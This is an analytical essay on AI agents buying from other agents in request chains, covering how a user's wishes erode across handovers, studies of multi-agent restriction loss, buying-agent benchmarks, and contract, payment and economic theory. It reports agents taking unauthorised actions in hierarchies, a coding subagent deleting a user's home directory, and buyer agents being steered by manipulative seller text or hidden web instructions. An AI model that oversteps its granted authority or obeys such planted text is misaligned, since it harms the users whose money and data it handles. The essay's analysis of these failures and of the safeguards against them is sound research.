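The chain is weaker evidence of the woman's wishes when her first grant is broader. Suppose she signs an open mandate that lets her assistant buy from any seller at any time, up to a total of $1,000. AP2's format allows this because conditions and expiry dates are both optional. The budget would cover 12,500 model runs at $0.08 each, and all of them would trace back to her signature, including those for jobs she never thought of.

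Anyone who accepts mandates could refuse the broadest ones. A bank might require an expiry date and a list of sellers. AP2 recommends the shortest expiry that allows the agent to finish its task. It also advises developers to notify users of purchases and give them a way to manage active mandates. Structured rules like those of South and colleagues help too, because a missing limit is easier to notice in a short list than in a conversation.

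But narrow grants make an agent less useful. If the assistant had to ask the woman about every unexpected purchase, she might as well do the research herself, or she might start approving requests without reading them. Many people do want to make the final decision themselves. In a PYMNTS survey, 56% of consumers would let an agent search for and compare products, but only 37% would let it authorise payments.

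Recurring purchases are the hardest case, since the person gives permission once and the agent may use it for months. Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question* notes that EMVCo's draft covers them, and that merchants will need to know whether a later purchase still falls within the original instructions. A signed limit such as "up to $20 a month from this seller" can settle that, but not whether the customer still wants the product or whether a standing instruction counts as a request for each purchase. The inference provider can tell roughly what its model run was for under the woman's original $5.00 grant for one report, but under the $1,000 mandate it learns little more than who signed.

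## Does what the person wanted survive the handovers?

In 2016, the blogger Scott Alexander imagined an economy in which automated companies trade mostly with one another. He expected nearly all of them to serve people in the end, because the earliest companies would have to sell to people, the next ones to those companies, and so on. But he thought this could fail by accident. If a hundred layers separated a company from the nearest person, and each did something slightly different from what the one before it wanted, the last could be doing something far from what the person wanted.

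The heat-pump chain has five steps rather than a hundred, but it can go wrong in the same way. The woman wants to know whom to trust with her heating. Each request in the chain is reasonable, and signed grants could show that every purchase was within her limits. Yet the checking agent might correct the prices in a report on firms that don't work in her town.

### How small losses compound

If each handover preserves a share f of what the person wanted, the share left after n handovers is fⁿ. If f is 0.98, about 90% is left after five handovers and about 13% after a hundred. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) uses the same formula with a 3% loss per handover, for a total loss of 14.1% after five and 26.3% after ten. Those rates are illustrative. He's estimate for coding subagents, 0.939 per handover, would leave 73% after five.

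The formula holds only under these assumptions:

- A wish has separate parts that either survive or get lost, such as "works in my town" and "has a licence".
- Every handover loses the same share of what is left.
- Losses never cancel out, and nobody repairs them.
- Every party has to interpret the whole request.

Some errors cancel out. If each layer is off by the same small amount in a random direction, the typical distance from the original request grows with the square root of the number of layers, so a hundred layers put the result about ten times as far off as one layer does. If every layer is off in the same direction, the result is a hundred times as far off. Sellers share a reason to err in the same direction, since cheaper work leaves each a larger margin.

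Many parties also don't need to interpret the request. The inference provider only has to run the right model on the draft, and the owner of the machines only has to keep them running. In the heat-pump chain, the assistant, the research service and the checking agent have to work out what somebody meant. If f is 0.98, those three handovers would preserve 94%.

Checks change the result more than any of this, provided that they use the original request. Let s be the share that survives up to some step. The step leaves fs, and a check against the original then recovers a share c of everything missing so far, which gives fs + c(1 − fs). However long the chain gets, the surviving share never falls below

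c / (1 − f(1 − c))

A check against the instruction that the step received is weaker, because it can't recover what that instruction had already lost. It only raises f. For f = 0.98, the results are:

| Check after every step | Left after 5 steps | Left after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 13% |
| Against the instruction received, recovering half of that step's loss | 95% | 37% |
| Against the original request, recovering a tenth of all losses so far | 93% | 85% |
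| Against the original request, recovering half of all losses so far | 98% | 98% |

A good local check does slightly better than a poor check against the original request in a short chain, but far worse in a long one. However, the checker needs the original request, and the basic payment messages don't include it. If the checker is an agent, someone may also have to check its work. For that reason, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends that at least one point in a chain verify the work against an independent source.

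### Facts survive better than limits

Researchers have tested chains of AI agents directly, though the chains are short and the agents don't pay each other. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (2025), models repeatedly translated a text and passed it on. Longer chains distorted the text more, although tighter instructions reduced the distortion.

Stronger models have since made simple copying much more reliable. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) wrote briefs containing twelve invented facts, such as who was responsible for a task and when it was due. Six agents rewrote the brief in turn, each seeing only the previous version. With a strong model, at least 97.3% of the facts survived all six rewrites in each of five message formats. When Zeng told the model to keep every name and number exactly as written, none were lost. A small model with 1.5 billion parameters preserved only 61–82%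 of the facts, depending on the format.

When the small model used a fixed set of labelled fields, it lost 20% of the facts in the first rewrite and only about five percentage points more over the next five rewrites, so its losses did not follow fⁿ. Converting the brief into the new format caused most of the loss.

Zeng also replaced one person's name with a wrong one halfway through chains of the small model. The wrong name was still there three steps later in 83–100% of cases. Nothing in the message indicated the right name, so even a much better model could not have corrected it without checking the original brief.

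Limits on what an agent may do are easier to lose than names and dates. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) uses the term "constraint drift" for when a limit may still appear in a prompt or summary but no longer controls what the agents do. Each agent can seem to comply when viewed alone.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, give the example of a document that nobody may send until a security review approves it. A reviewing agent notices that the approval is missing, but the handover note describes the approval as a formality, and the next agent tries to send the document. In all 1,296 of their main test runs, the reviewer had correctly identified the restriction. When the note left the approval for a later agent to sort out, the approval requirement stopped working as a restriction in 76.7% of runs, and the next agent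 chose a forbidden action in 60.8%.

Sun and colleagues asked for the kinds of summary they suspected of causing harm, so these rates don't show how often ordinary handovers fail. Their test of repairs is more useful. They took 64 handover notes, most of them damaged, and ran each one twice. Without a repair, the next agent chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When they restored the original restriction in full, it never did. Telling the agent to check its authorisation reduced the rate to 1.6%, but the uncorrected note could still mislead anyone who read it later.

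### More levels, more unauthorised actions

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, used real chains of separate agents. They wrote 600 office tasks that combined permitted preparation with actions that the user had reserved for later approval. An agent might have to draft a referral letter, for example, while a tool for faxing it was also available. There were no attackers or hidden instructions. In the hierarchies, supervisors divided up the work and passed it down through one to three levels to the workers that used the tools. These are averages over five models:

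| Arrangement | Tasks with an unauthorised action | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| One agent alone | 0.4% | 85% |
| Network of equals | 0.7% | 86% |
| Hierarchy with one level of supervisors | 2.7% | 94% |
| Hierarchy with two levels | 11.7% | 98% |
| Hierarchy with three levels | 19.8% | 99% |

More than 70% of the lost restrictions disappeared at the first handover, whether the hierarchy had one level or three, which suggests that compounding losses weren't the main cause of the increase. Xu and colleagues conclude that the extra levels mostly gave agents more chances to act on an already damaged instruction. Deeper hierarchies also had more workers and more handovers, so depth may not be the only cause. But the number of workers alone can't explain the increase, since networks of eight agents of equal rank almost never broke a restriction.

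Using a cheaper model for the workers led to more unauthorised actions. When GPT-5.6 Sol led a hierarchy, it often dropped the restriction, but workers running on the same model still took unauthorised actions in only 1.0% of tasks. With the cheaper GPT-5.4 nano as the workers, the rate was 24.9%. Having a capable agent subcontract to inexpensive ones is a natural way to save money, but testing the capable agent alone would not reveal this problem.

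Xu and colleagues connect their results to an incident in July 2026. A user asked OpenAI's Codex to clean up one project folder, and a subagent deleted most of the user's home directory. OpenAI confirmed the deletion and said the agent had full access to the file system, which the user's request had not authorised.

They also compared two defences. The first checked every proposed action against rules derived from the user's original request. It reduced unauthorised actions for every set of models and lowered completion by only 1.6 percentage points overall. The second passed the rules down the chain and let each agent narrow but not widen them. It prevented all unauthorised actions, but blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary steps agents attempted and lowered completion by up to 36.3 points. The agents couldn't foresee what later work would require, so they narrowed the rules too far.

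Permissions that can only shrink, such as the signed grants in the heat-pump chain, would stop the checking agent from overspending. But if the research service wrongly assumed that a check needs no outside model, its grant would block the $0.08 purchase, even though the woman's own grant allowed it.

### Errors that later agents catch

Not every error reaches the end of a chain. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, simulated a company in which several agents handled a customer's request for a discount. In one run, a finance manager said he personally favoured 18%, but the pricing committee had not approved it. A summary left out the lack of approval, the sales records listed the request as reviewed, and the customer received a final email saying the discount was approved. The email misstated the discount's status in 38 of 150 runs. Wrong information appeared during a handover in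 96 cases, but didn't reach the customer in 60 of them.

In another of their simulations, five service agents could each compensate a customer up to their own limit. Together they exceeded the company's overall cap in 47 of 60 runs, even though they could look up earlier payments. Signed grants have the same weakness when a chain branches.

Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026), in *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, found that an influence on the first agent faded along the chain. Three agents in turn judged whether a Taiwanese official should lose office in a recall vote, on a scale from −1 to +1. Ten slanted social-media comments moved the first agent's opinion by 0.171. The shift was 0.105 for the second agent and 0.078 for the third, 54% less than for the first. Every agent had the same official evidence, and the later ones moved part of the way back towards their own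 reading of it.

Access to the evidence probably explains why this result differs from Zeng's wrong name, which nobody could check. But re-reading the evidence may not protect an unusual wish. If only the woman's assistant knows her good reason for avoiding the largest local installer, a later agent that judges installers by their reviews might recommend that firm anyway.

In *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning*, Ao, Gao and Simchi-Levi (2026) tested whether access to the original records helps a reviewer correct agents' plans. The agents assigned appointments to service providers using short reports from specialists. Their first plans were correct in five of eight cases. A reviewer who saw only the reports also got five right, while one who could open the original records got all eight right, after reading 2.25 more records on average. Eight cases is a small sample,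 but Ao and colleagues also calculated that the plans based only on reports were already the best possible with that information, so more careful thought would not have helped.

### Mistakes in a single purchase

None of those experiments involved agents buying from other firms. The studies of buying agents test one buyer at a time, so they help to show how much of what the person wanted might be lost in a single step, but they can't show what happens when one bad purchase feeds into the next.

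The most detailed is *Agent Money Benchmark*, from November 2026, which tested twelve configurations with real payments. Its 80 payment tasks fall into three groups:

| Main challenge | Successful runs | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Calculation and accounting | 276 of 324 | 85% |
| Buying data within a budget | 304 of 324 | 94% |
| Dishonest sellers | 205 of 312 | 66% |

Most agents could keep to a budget, but many paid sellers they should have refused. Nine of the twelve configurations were deceived by a dishonest seller at least once. When a seller asked an agent to pay again for data it had already bought, the agent did so in 52 of 108 cases. Agents also accepted 60 of 343 quotes above the list price. Together, these two mistakes accounted for 79% of the recorded scams. An ordinary program could prevent many of them by comparing each bill with earlier receipts and the price list.

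The models differed widely. The three best, Claude Fable 5.2, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra, made no payment or budget errors and each failed only one of the 80 tasks, while GPT-6 Luna passed 36. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay twice, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted them all. If three buyers in a row each had the success rate of the best models, and nobody caught their errors, about 96% of jobs would go through without a failure. At GPT-6 Luna's rate, about 9% would. These estimates assume that failures are independent, which may be wrong if all three buyers run on the same model.

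A client could get a bad answer even when the payment record was clean. The best configuration, Claude Fable 5.2, averaged 74 out of 100 and passed only 43 of the 76 research questions. On one question, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Luna spent $0.0075 on the same price data, but GLM scored 87 and Luna scored zero.

Another question was why the betting odds of a US interest-rate cut had jumped that day. GPT-6 Astra found that it was the odds of a rate rise that had moved, and scored 72. DeepSeek V4 Pro spent nearly twice as much on data, didn't verify the market for the right meeting, and scored zero. A useful answer had to correct the mistake in the client's question, but a subcontractor told only to find news about rate cuts could follow that instruction exactly and still miss the mistake.

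The benchmark's team estimates that agents wasted between $21.0 and $70.8 of every $100, with half the money going to each type of task. These figures call for caution because they include the cost of running the models, and because a duplicate charge of $0.001 makes a task's whole cost count as waste. For Claude Fable 5.2, $19.60 of the $21.0 comes from research answers that lost marks. Each configuration also attempted each task only once, and the team works for BlockRun, which operates the gateway that connected the test to the AI models.

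### Buying in a simulated market

The sellers in *Agent Money Benchmark* followed set patterns, but *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft project (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), put AI agents on both sides of a simulated market. In the larger version, 100 agents acting for customers bought meals or building work from 300 agents acting for businesses. A customer might want a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating. If the order missed any requirement, it was worth nothing to the customer, who still had to pay.

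When the buyers received a shortlist of the three best matches, the strongest models came close to the best possible result. They did worse when they had to search for themselves. As the number of search results rose from three to 100, the total benefit to customers fell by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they could see.

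The buyers also tended to take the first offer they received. In a test with three identical businesses, they chose the first offer 60–100% of the time, depending on the model and the market. Bansal and colleagues describe this as a 10- to 30-fold advantage for the fastest seller, although the smallest advantage they report is 4.5-fold. If real agents behaved like this, sellers would gain more from replying quickly than from doing better work.

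Some sellers caused further losses by making false claims about themselves or their rivals, and others by writing text intended to steer an AI buyer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but GPT-4o and two smaller open models often sent all their payments to the manipulative seller. These losses came from sellers replacing what the customer wanted with what they wanted, rather than from careless copying of the request.

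*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) found similar weaknesses in agents that shop from product pages. A product's position on the page strongly affected whether an agent chose it, and different models favored different positions. When Google replaced the preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's bias switched from the bottom row to the top, and the products' market shares changed substantially. A customer could give the same instruction before and after such an update and get a different product.

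These two studies used models from 2025. *Agent Money Benchmark* suggests that the best models of late 2026 are much harder to fool, but the cheaper models it tested still made similar mistakes, and a seller on a thin margin has a reason to use those models.

### Specifications, inspection and warranties

Human supply chains can be long too, and they often work without passing the customer's wishes along. A steel mill that makes wire for car-seat springs never learns what the driver wants. It has to meet a published grade for strength and thickness. The spring maker tests samples, and if the seat fails, the buyer can claim against the seller under a warranty. The customer's wishes only have to be passed along until someone turns them into a specification. After that, each firm can check its supplier's work against a fixed text.

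These chains still go wrong when each firm sees only the orders from the next firm along. In the Beer Game, players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. A small, temporary change in what customers buy can cause wild swings in the factory's orders, which economists call the bullwhip effect. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) summarises a 2006 experiment by Croson and Donohue, in which letting players see one another's stock reduced the swings but did not end them. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) reports that AI agents in these roles can make different decisions from one run to the next even when customer demand and stocks are the same, which is another source of instability.

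Agent chains could use the same tools. The woman's assistant could turn her request into a list of requirements: each firm must serve her postcode, hold a current licence and have quoted a price this year. Every party would pass that list on unchanged, much as Zeng's agents did when they had to keep names and numbers exactly. The assistant could then check the finished report by looking up a few licence numbers itself instead of relying on the research service's summary.

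The list will still leave things out. A firm could meet every condition but have no free dates until spring, and the woman would have mentioned timing if anyone had asked her. Some of what she wants, such as an installer she can trust, is also hard to turn into a test.

Warranties are the least developed of the three. An x402 buyer depends on the seller's goodwill for a refund. Diagon's buyers could withhold part of the price, but they often misjudged the work. Even a reliable refund would cover only a small part of the possible loss. If the checking agent missed a false licence, the research service might get its $0.50 back, but the woman could have paid thousands of dollars to the wrong installer.

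## Whom does the law treat as the buyer?

When the checking agent pays $0.08 for a model run, the legal buyer is the company that operates the agent, even if nobody there knows about the purchase. The agent cannot claim a refund or sue over bad work, because in law a program is neither a buyer nor a seller.

### Contracts that nobody read

In July 2024, the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted the Model Law on Automated Contracting. It covers contracts made with AI, including machine-to-machine transactions, according to the UN Information Service (2024). The model law has legal force only where a state enacts it.

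Under Article 5 of the UNCITRAL text, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because no person reviewed it. Article 7 determines whose contract it is by attributing the system's actions using any method the parties have agreed on or, if there is none, to "the person who uses the system for that purpose". A surprising result is not enough to deny attribution.

According to UNCITRAL's guide to the law, the user doesn't have to know about each thing the system does, and a court doesn't have to establish what the user had in mind. To identify the user, a court can ask who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who gained from the action, what kind of contract it was and what is customary in the trade. The checking agent's operator deployed it, controls its settings and keeps the $0.42 left after the model run. The woman did none of these things, although she benefits indirectly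 from the check.

The US rule is older. It comes from the 1999 Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which every state except New York has adopted, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts*, the state's version of section 14, allows the parties' "electronic agents" to form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" their actions or the terms. An electronic agent is any program that can act without a person's review, so an online shop's order system counts. The drafters regarded such a program as a tool and thought the intention behind the contract comes from how people program and use it.

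Those drafters mainly had preset programs in mind, but they expected that programs might one day learn and left courts to adapt the definition. The UN model law explicitly covers systems that can respond differently to the same input. According to a draft of UNCITRAL's guide, it can be hard to trace an AI system's output to a particular party's will, which had raised doubts about whether contracts made with such systems were valid. The test in Article 7 is who used the system rather than who wanted the result, which avoids that difficulty.

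Companies can also be responsible for their software without any special rule. A Canadian tribunal held Air Canada liable after its chatbot promised a passenger a price that the airline did not want to offer (Desai and Riedl, 2026, *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*).

### Why a program is not a legal agent

The word "agent" has a narrower meaning in law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US common law, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who agree that one, the agent, will act on behalf of the other, the principal, and under the principal's control. A "person" here can be an individual, a company, a government or another body that can hold rights and owe obligations. Kleinberger (2011) concludes in a textbook that a computer program cannot be an agent, even if it serves as an intermediary.

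Desai and Riedl give two reasons for excluding software from the law of agency. Software cannot consent to an agency relationship, and it does not fear the penalties that discourage human agents from exceeding their authority. *AI Agents are not ready* adds that trainers, hosts, application developers and users all shape what an AI agent does, so the agent lacks the single principal that the law assumes.

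The woman's assistant is therefore her tool in law, however much discretion it has. The companies further down the chain are legal persons, so they could be agents. If they were, the rules on subagents would decide whether their purchases were attributed to her.

A subagent is a person an agent appoints to do work the agent agreed to do for the principal. The agent remains responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, explains that an agent generally may not pass its work on unless an emergency leaves no time to ask the principal, or the agent reasonably believes, from something the principal has communicated, that the principal consents.

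California's list of exceptions is more specific. Under section 2349 of the California Civil Code, and unless the principal has forbidden it, an agent can delegate in four cases:

- The act is "purely mechanical".
- The agent cannot do it, and the subagent lawfully can.
- Delegating such work is customary in that place.
- The principal has specifically authorised it.

If the woman had hired the research company as her agent, it would be spending money from her account on her behalf. Renting a processor might count as purely mechanical, but judging whether an installer's reviews are genuine would not. The second case might apply if the research company had no way to check a draft. If the checking company were lawfully appointed as a subagent, it would represent her just as the research company does, under section 2351. If none of the four cases applied, the research company would become the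 checking company's principal, and under section 2350 the woman would have "no connection" with the checking company, even though the chain of requests would still run from her to the check.

In the example, neither company is likely to be her agent. The research company sells a finished report at a fixed price, decides how to produce it and keeps $0.90. An ordinary seller owes her the report but not the loyalty an agent would owe her throughout the matter. However, Kolt quotes the *Restatement*'s warning that an intermediary's role is often ambiguous. A research service that charged her for its time and passed on its suppliers' bills would look much more like an agent.

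### Who owes the $0.08?

If every company in the chain is an ordinary seller, the chain is a series of separate contracts:

| Purchase | Program that makes it | Likely buyer in law | Whom the buyer can claim against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report, $2.00 | The assistant | The woman | Research company |
| Check, $0.50 | Research service | Research company | Operator of the checking agent |
| Model run, $0.08 | Checking agent | Operator of the checking agent | Inference provider |

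The operator of the checking agent owes the $0.08. An x402 buyer normally pays at once, so the debt matters only if settlement fails after the provider has run the model. The provider would then have a valid claim, but it would know only a wallet address, and identifying the owner would cost far more than eight cents.

The operator would probably still owe the money even if it had been buying for someone else. According to Desai and Riedl, when an agent makes a contract within its authority and the seller knows who the principal is, the contract is between the seller and the principal. If the seller doesn't know who the principal is, or that there is one, the agent is also a party to the contract. A seller who has seen only a wallet address could therefore hold the company behind the wallet to the deal. This rule gives human agents a reason to name their principals, but not programs, which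 have no money of their own to lose.

If the checking agent buys the wrong thing, such as a run of an image model that cannot read the draft, the operator bears the loss, because the provider delivered what the agent ordered. The operator still owes the research company a check. If the check is bad, the research company can claim against the operator, and if the report is bad, the woman can claim against the research company. Each buyer claims against its own seller, whose terms may limit the claim.

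Article 8 of the model law contains an optional exception for obvious errors. A seller cannot rely on an action that the buyer could not reasonably have expected if the seller knew or should have known that the buyer did not expect it. If the checking agent offered $80 for an eight-cent run, the provider could probably not keep the money. If the agent paid nine cents, or chose a slightly worse model, the provider would have no reason to suspect a mistake. The exception therefore gives little protection against the small misjudgements that are most likely to build up along a chain.

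### Authorised and unauthorised payments

Contract law determines who owes the price, while payment law determines when a bank or card company must return money that left an account without the owner's permission. Under both US and EU payment law, poor goods alone do not make a payment unauthorised.

In the US, Regulation E covers electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. A transfer is unauthorised if a person other than the consumer started it without actual authority and the consumer received no benefit from it. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen debit card within two business days loses at most $50. But if she gives her card to someone who spends more than she allowed, she generally bears the whole loss until she tells the bank that this person may no longer use it.

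That exception could easily apply to AI agents. Suppose the woman gives her assistant her debit card and a $5 cap, and it spends $50. Regulation E's definition of a person covers people and organisations but not programs, so a bank could argue that the assistant is her tool and she made the transfer herself. It could also argue that she gave her card to the company behind the assistant, which exceeded her instructions. If either argument succeeded, the bank would not have to refund her.

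A hijacked assistant is a harder case. If hidden text on a web page makes it pay a fraudster, the woman can argue that the fraudster started the transfer without her authority, while the bank can point out that the transfer came from software she had set up to make payments. Visa warns that there may be no clear precedents yet, and that it is unclear whether the user, the seller, the model's developer or the agent's host should be responsible.

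Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a payment is authorised only if the payer has consented to it in the form agreed with her bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. It can charge her up to €50 if someone used a lost or stolen card, and the full loss if she was grossly negligent. For online payments, she usually has to confirm her identity in two ways, and her approval has to be linked to a specific amount and payee. Banks can skip these checks for many payments of up to €30, which would include the $2.00 report.

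An agent that picks the seller and price while its user is away does not fit that procedure, because the user approved a range of purchases rather than one amount and one payee. Signed mandates can serve as evidence of what she approved, but someone still has to decide whether consent to the range is consent to each payment within it. EU law partly addresses this for payments that a seller initiates, such as direct debits. If the payer did not approve an exact amount and the charge is higher than she could reasonably have expected, she can get the money back even though she authorised the payment. That right would not cover a payment that her own agent sends.

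These protections also weaken further down the chain. Regulation E covers only accounts held for personal, family or household purposes, and EU law lets businesses and their banks contract out of several of the rules. The woman's $2.00 could qualify for protection, but the $0.50 and the $0.08 are business payments. If a business sends stablecoins from a wallet it controls itself, it has no bank to ask for a refund.

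Reversing one payment doesn't reverse the others. Suppose the woman paid by card and her card company took the $2.00 back from the research company. By then the research company would have spent $1.10 on data and the check. It authorised those purchases itself, so its suppliers could keep the money. Visa notes that the time limits and evidence rules for card disputes assume one clear order placed at human speed. It also notes that there is no settled way to reverse a mistaken payment when agents pay other agents in a chain.

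### What regulators did in 2025 and 2026

Much of the official work in these two years concerned AI or stablecoins in general rather than agent payments specifically. In February 2025, the European Commission announced that it was withdrawing its proposal for an AI Liability Directive. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive remains in place, and member states have to transpose it by December 2026. As *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* explains, the directive makes producers strictly liable for defective software, including defects that arise when a system learns after its release. However, it compensates for injury, damaged property and lost data, not for money spent on the wrong report.

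The EU AI Act's transparency rules, which began to apply in August 2026, include a duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. This duty has little effect on a sale between two programs. In November 2025, EU negotiators provisionally agreed on a new Payment Services Regulation that would make banks refund customers tricked by fraudsters posing as the bank, but a web page that misleads a customer's software is a different kind of fraud.

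In January 2025, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed applying the rules on unauthorised transfers to some stablecoin accounts, but it withdrew the proposal that May. The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, regulates the companies that issue stablecoins and the reserves they hold. It does not give buyers a general right to reverse a mistaken purchase.

Other bodies have addressed agents more directly, but not in binding rules. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, consulted in 2026 on responsible AI adoption. According to *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, the board asked whether its proposed practices could deal with agentic AI. The European Law Institute adopted model rules in 2025 for digital assistants that make consumer contracts. For businesses, there is so far only a working draft, which the institute has not approved (Rodríguez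 de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026, *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*).

None of the binding measures described here settles who should bear the loss when an agent with valid authority buys something its user did not want. For now, that depends mostly on contracts and on older rules written for people.

### Is a legal buyer someone who asked?

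The law can assign almost any purchase in a request chain to a person or organisation. A defender of the human-request criterion could argue that this is enough to satisfy it. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* comes close to this view in holding that even when software starts the demand for a service, the demand is ultimately attributable to a human or an institution.

There is a good case for attributing an agent's requests to its operator. People often ask for things in general terms and leave the details to others. A restaurant owner who tells the kitchen to keep flour in stock has asked for next month's flour, even if she never sees the order. The operator of the checking agent likewise set it up to rent models, so it is reasonable to say the operator asked for model runs. Attribution also gives the operator a reason to limit what the agent buys, because the operator pays for it. And a court can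 apply the test without working out what anyone was thinking.

That last advantage is also the main problem. If the human-request criterion followed these rules, it would exclude almost nothing, because they attribute an agent's purchase to its user whether or not the user knew about it, expected it or wanted it. The wallet on Base that paid one address three times a second has a legal user too, and so might an agent that its owner has forgotten. If a person or company switches on a money-maximiser, the rules attribute its purchases to them, however far those purchases stray from what they had in mind.

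The buyer also doesn't have to be human. For most steps in the heat-pump chain it is a company, and the law doesn't require anyone at that company to have made a request. Attribution can also leave out someone who did make a request. The woman asked for the report that the model run helped to produce, but she isn't a party to the contract for the run, which is between two companies.

Attribution is therefore weak evidence that anyone asked for a purchase, though it is good evidence of who must answer for it. It is most persuasive as evidence of a request when the legal buyer set the program up to buy that particular kind of thing, but then the evidence comes mainly from the instruction. Payment law can count a purchase as authorised against the buyer's express wishes, although its focus on consent makes it look more promising than attribution. If the woman's assistant ignores her $5 cap and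 pays $50, her bank may treat the payment as authorised.

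## Does distance from people change whom production serves?

The checking agent's operator pays for a model run so that it can sell a check, and the research company buys the check so that it can sell a report. Economists call this derived demand, because the buyer wants something only for what it helps to produce. Final demand consists of purchases for end use, such as the woman's purchase of the report. Shahidi and colleagues class the demand for AI agents as derived too, because people want an agent's results, such as a list of gas grill prices, and don't enjoy watching it compile them.

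If derived demand always leads back to final demand, a supplier ten steps from the nearest human customer still works for that customer, however badly it understands what she wants. It is unclear, though, whether machines could keep trading with each other without any human customer.

### Leontief's accounts

The economist Wassily Leontief developed input-output accounting to work out how much every industry has to produce to meet a given final demand. Let aᵢⱼ be the dollars' worth of industry i's output that industry j uses for each dollar of its own sales. Industry i's total sales xᵢ are its sales to final buyers, yᵢ, plus its sales to other industries:

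xᵢ = yᵢ + Σⱼ aᵢⱼ xⱼ

For all industries together this is x = y + Ax, which gives

x = (I − A)⁻¹ y

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The inverse equals the infinite sum I + A + A² + A³ + … if the terms shrink fast enough. The first term gives what final buyers purchase, the second gives the inputs needed to make it, the third gives the inputs to those inputs, and so on.

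Take two automated services, one selling analysis and the other data. Each spends $0.90 of every dollar it earns on the other's output. People buy $100 of analysis and nothing else. To supply it, the analysis service buys $90 of data, for which the data service needs $81 of analysis, for which the analysis service needs $72.90 of data. The whole series adds up to $1,000:

| Amounts in dollars | Analysis service | Data service | Both |
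|---|---|---|---|
| Sales to people | 100.0 | 0 | 100.0 |
| Sales to the other service | 426.3 | 473.7 | 900.0 |
| Total sales | 526.3 | 473.7 | 1,000.0 |
| Purchases from the other service | 473.7 | 426.3 | 900.0 |
| Left over as income | 52.6 | 47.4 | 100.0 |

Machines are the buyers in 90% of these sales, but all of the sales happen because people spent $100. If people stopped spending, y would be zero and so would x. The trade would shrink gradually if each service kept spending 90% of what it had just earned, with only about 35% of it left after ten rounds.

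The income left over, which goes to wages, interest and profits, also comes to $100. In Leontief's accounts, total income always equals total final demand, however much the industries sell to one another.

### Counting the steps to final use

Antràs, Chor and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring the Upstreamness of Production and Trade Flows*, turned distance from final use into a number. They multiply each part of an industry's output by its number of steps from the final buyer, counting the final sale as one, and divide by the industry's total output:

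Uᵢ = (1·yᵢ + 2·Σⱼ aᵢⱼ yⱼ + 3·Σⱼ Σₖ aᵢⱼ aⱼₖ yₖ + …) / xᵢ

They prove that a simpler rule gives the same answer. An industry's upstreamness is one plus the average upstreamness of its buyers, weighted by the share of its output each one buys, with final buyers counting as zero. The data service sells everything to the analysis service, so its upstreamness is one higher than the analysis service's. The analysis service sells 81% of its output to the data service. Solving the two equations gives 9.5 for analysis and 10.5 for data, and the average dollar of sales is exactly ten steps from final use.

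Changing the share that each service spends on the other shows how little this distance reveals about the purpose of the trade:

| Spent on the other service | Total sales | Sales between machines | Average distance | Bought by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $200 | 50% | 2 steps | $100 |
| 90% | $1,000 | 90% | 10 steps | $100 |
| 99% | $10,000 | 99% | 100 steps | $100 |

The heat-pump chain is much closer to its customer. The report is one step from final use, the data and the check are two steps away, and the model run is three. The average distance, weighted by price, is 1.4 steps. Programs make 64 of the chain's 65 requests but only 37% of its purchases by value, excluding the machine rent.

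Human industries can be further away than that. Antràs and colleagues used American accounts for 2002 and found an average upstreamness of 2.09 across 426 industries. Cars were at 1.00, primary copper smelting at 4.36 and petrochemicals at 4.65, the highest. Aroca, Dietzenbacher and colleagues argue in *Beyond Commodities and Industries* that the calculation mishandles the underlying tables, so the exact figures may be wrong. Still, few people would say that petrochemicals serve nobody, since plastics and medicines end up in people's homes.

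Upstreamness has a more serious weakness for this purpose, because Antràs and colleagues follow the usual practice in national accounts and count investment as a final use, along with consumption, changes in stocks and net exports. A factory that sells all its robots to mining companies, which keep them as equipment, therefore has an upstreamness of one, about the same as a maker of dining tables. An economy that produced only equipment for making more equipment could look very close to its final users.

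### Production without customers

Von Neumann, in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium*, first published in 1937, described an economy of this kind. Goods are made mainly from each other, and production can be circular, with two goods each needed to make the other. Peskin (2019) points out in *Economic Growth and Price Equilibrium* that the model does not separate producers from consumers and has only processes that turn some goods into others. The model treats workers somewhat like draft animals, whose food is an input, and owners save everything they earn. In equilibrium, the whole economy grows at a constant rate.

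Scott Alexander's example from 2016 has the same structure. One company uses steel to make mining robots, and another uses mining robots to make steel. Each sells to the other, and they could keep expanding whether or not anyone else wanted steel or robots.

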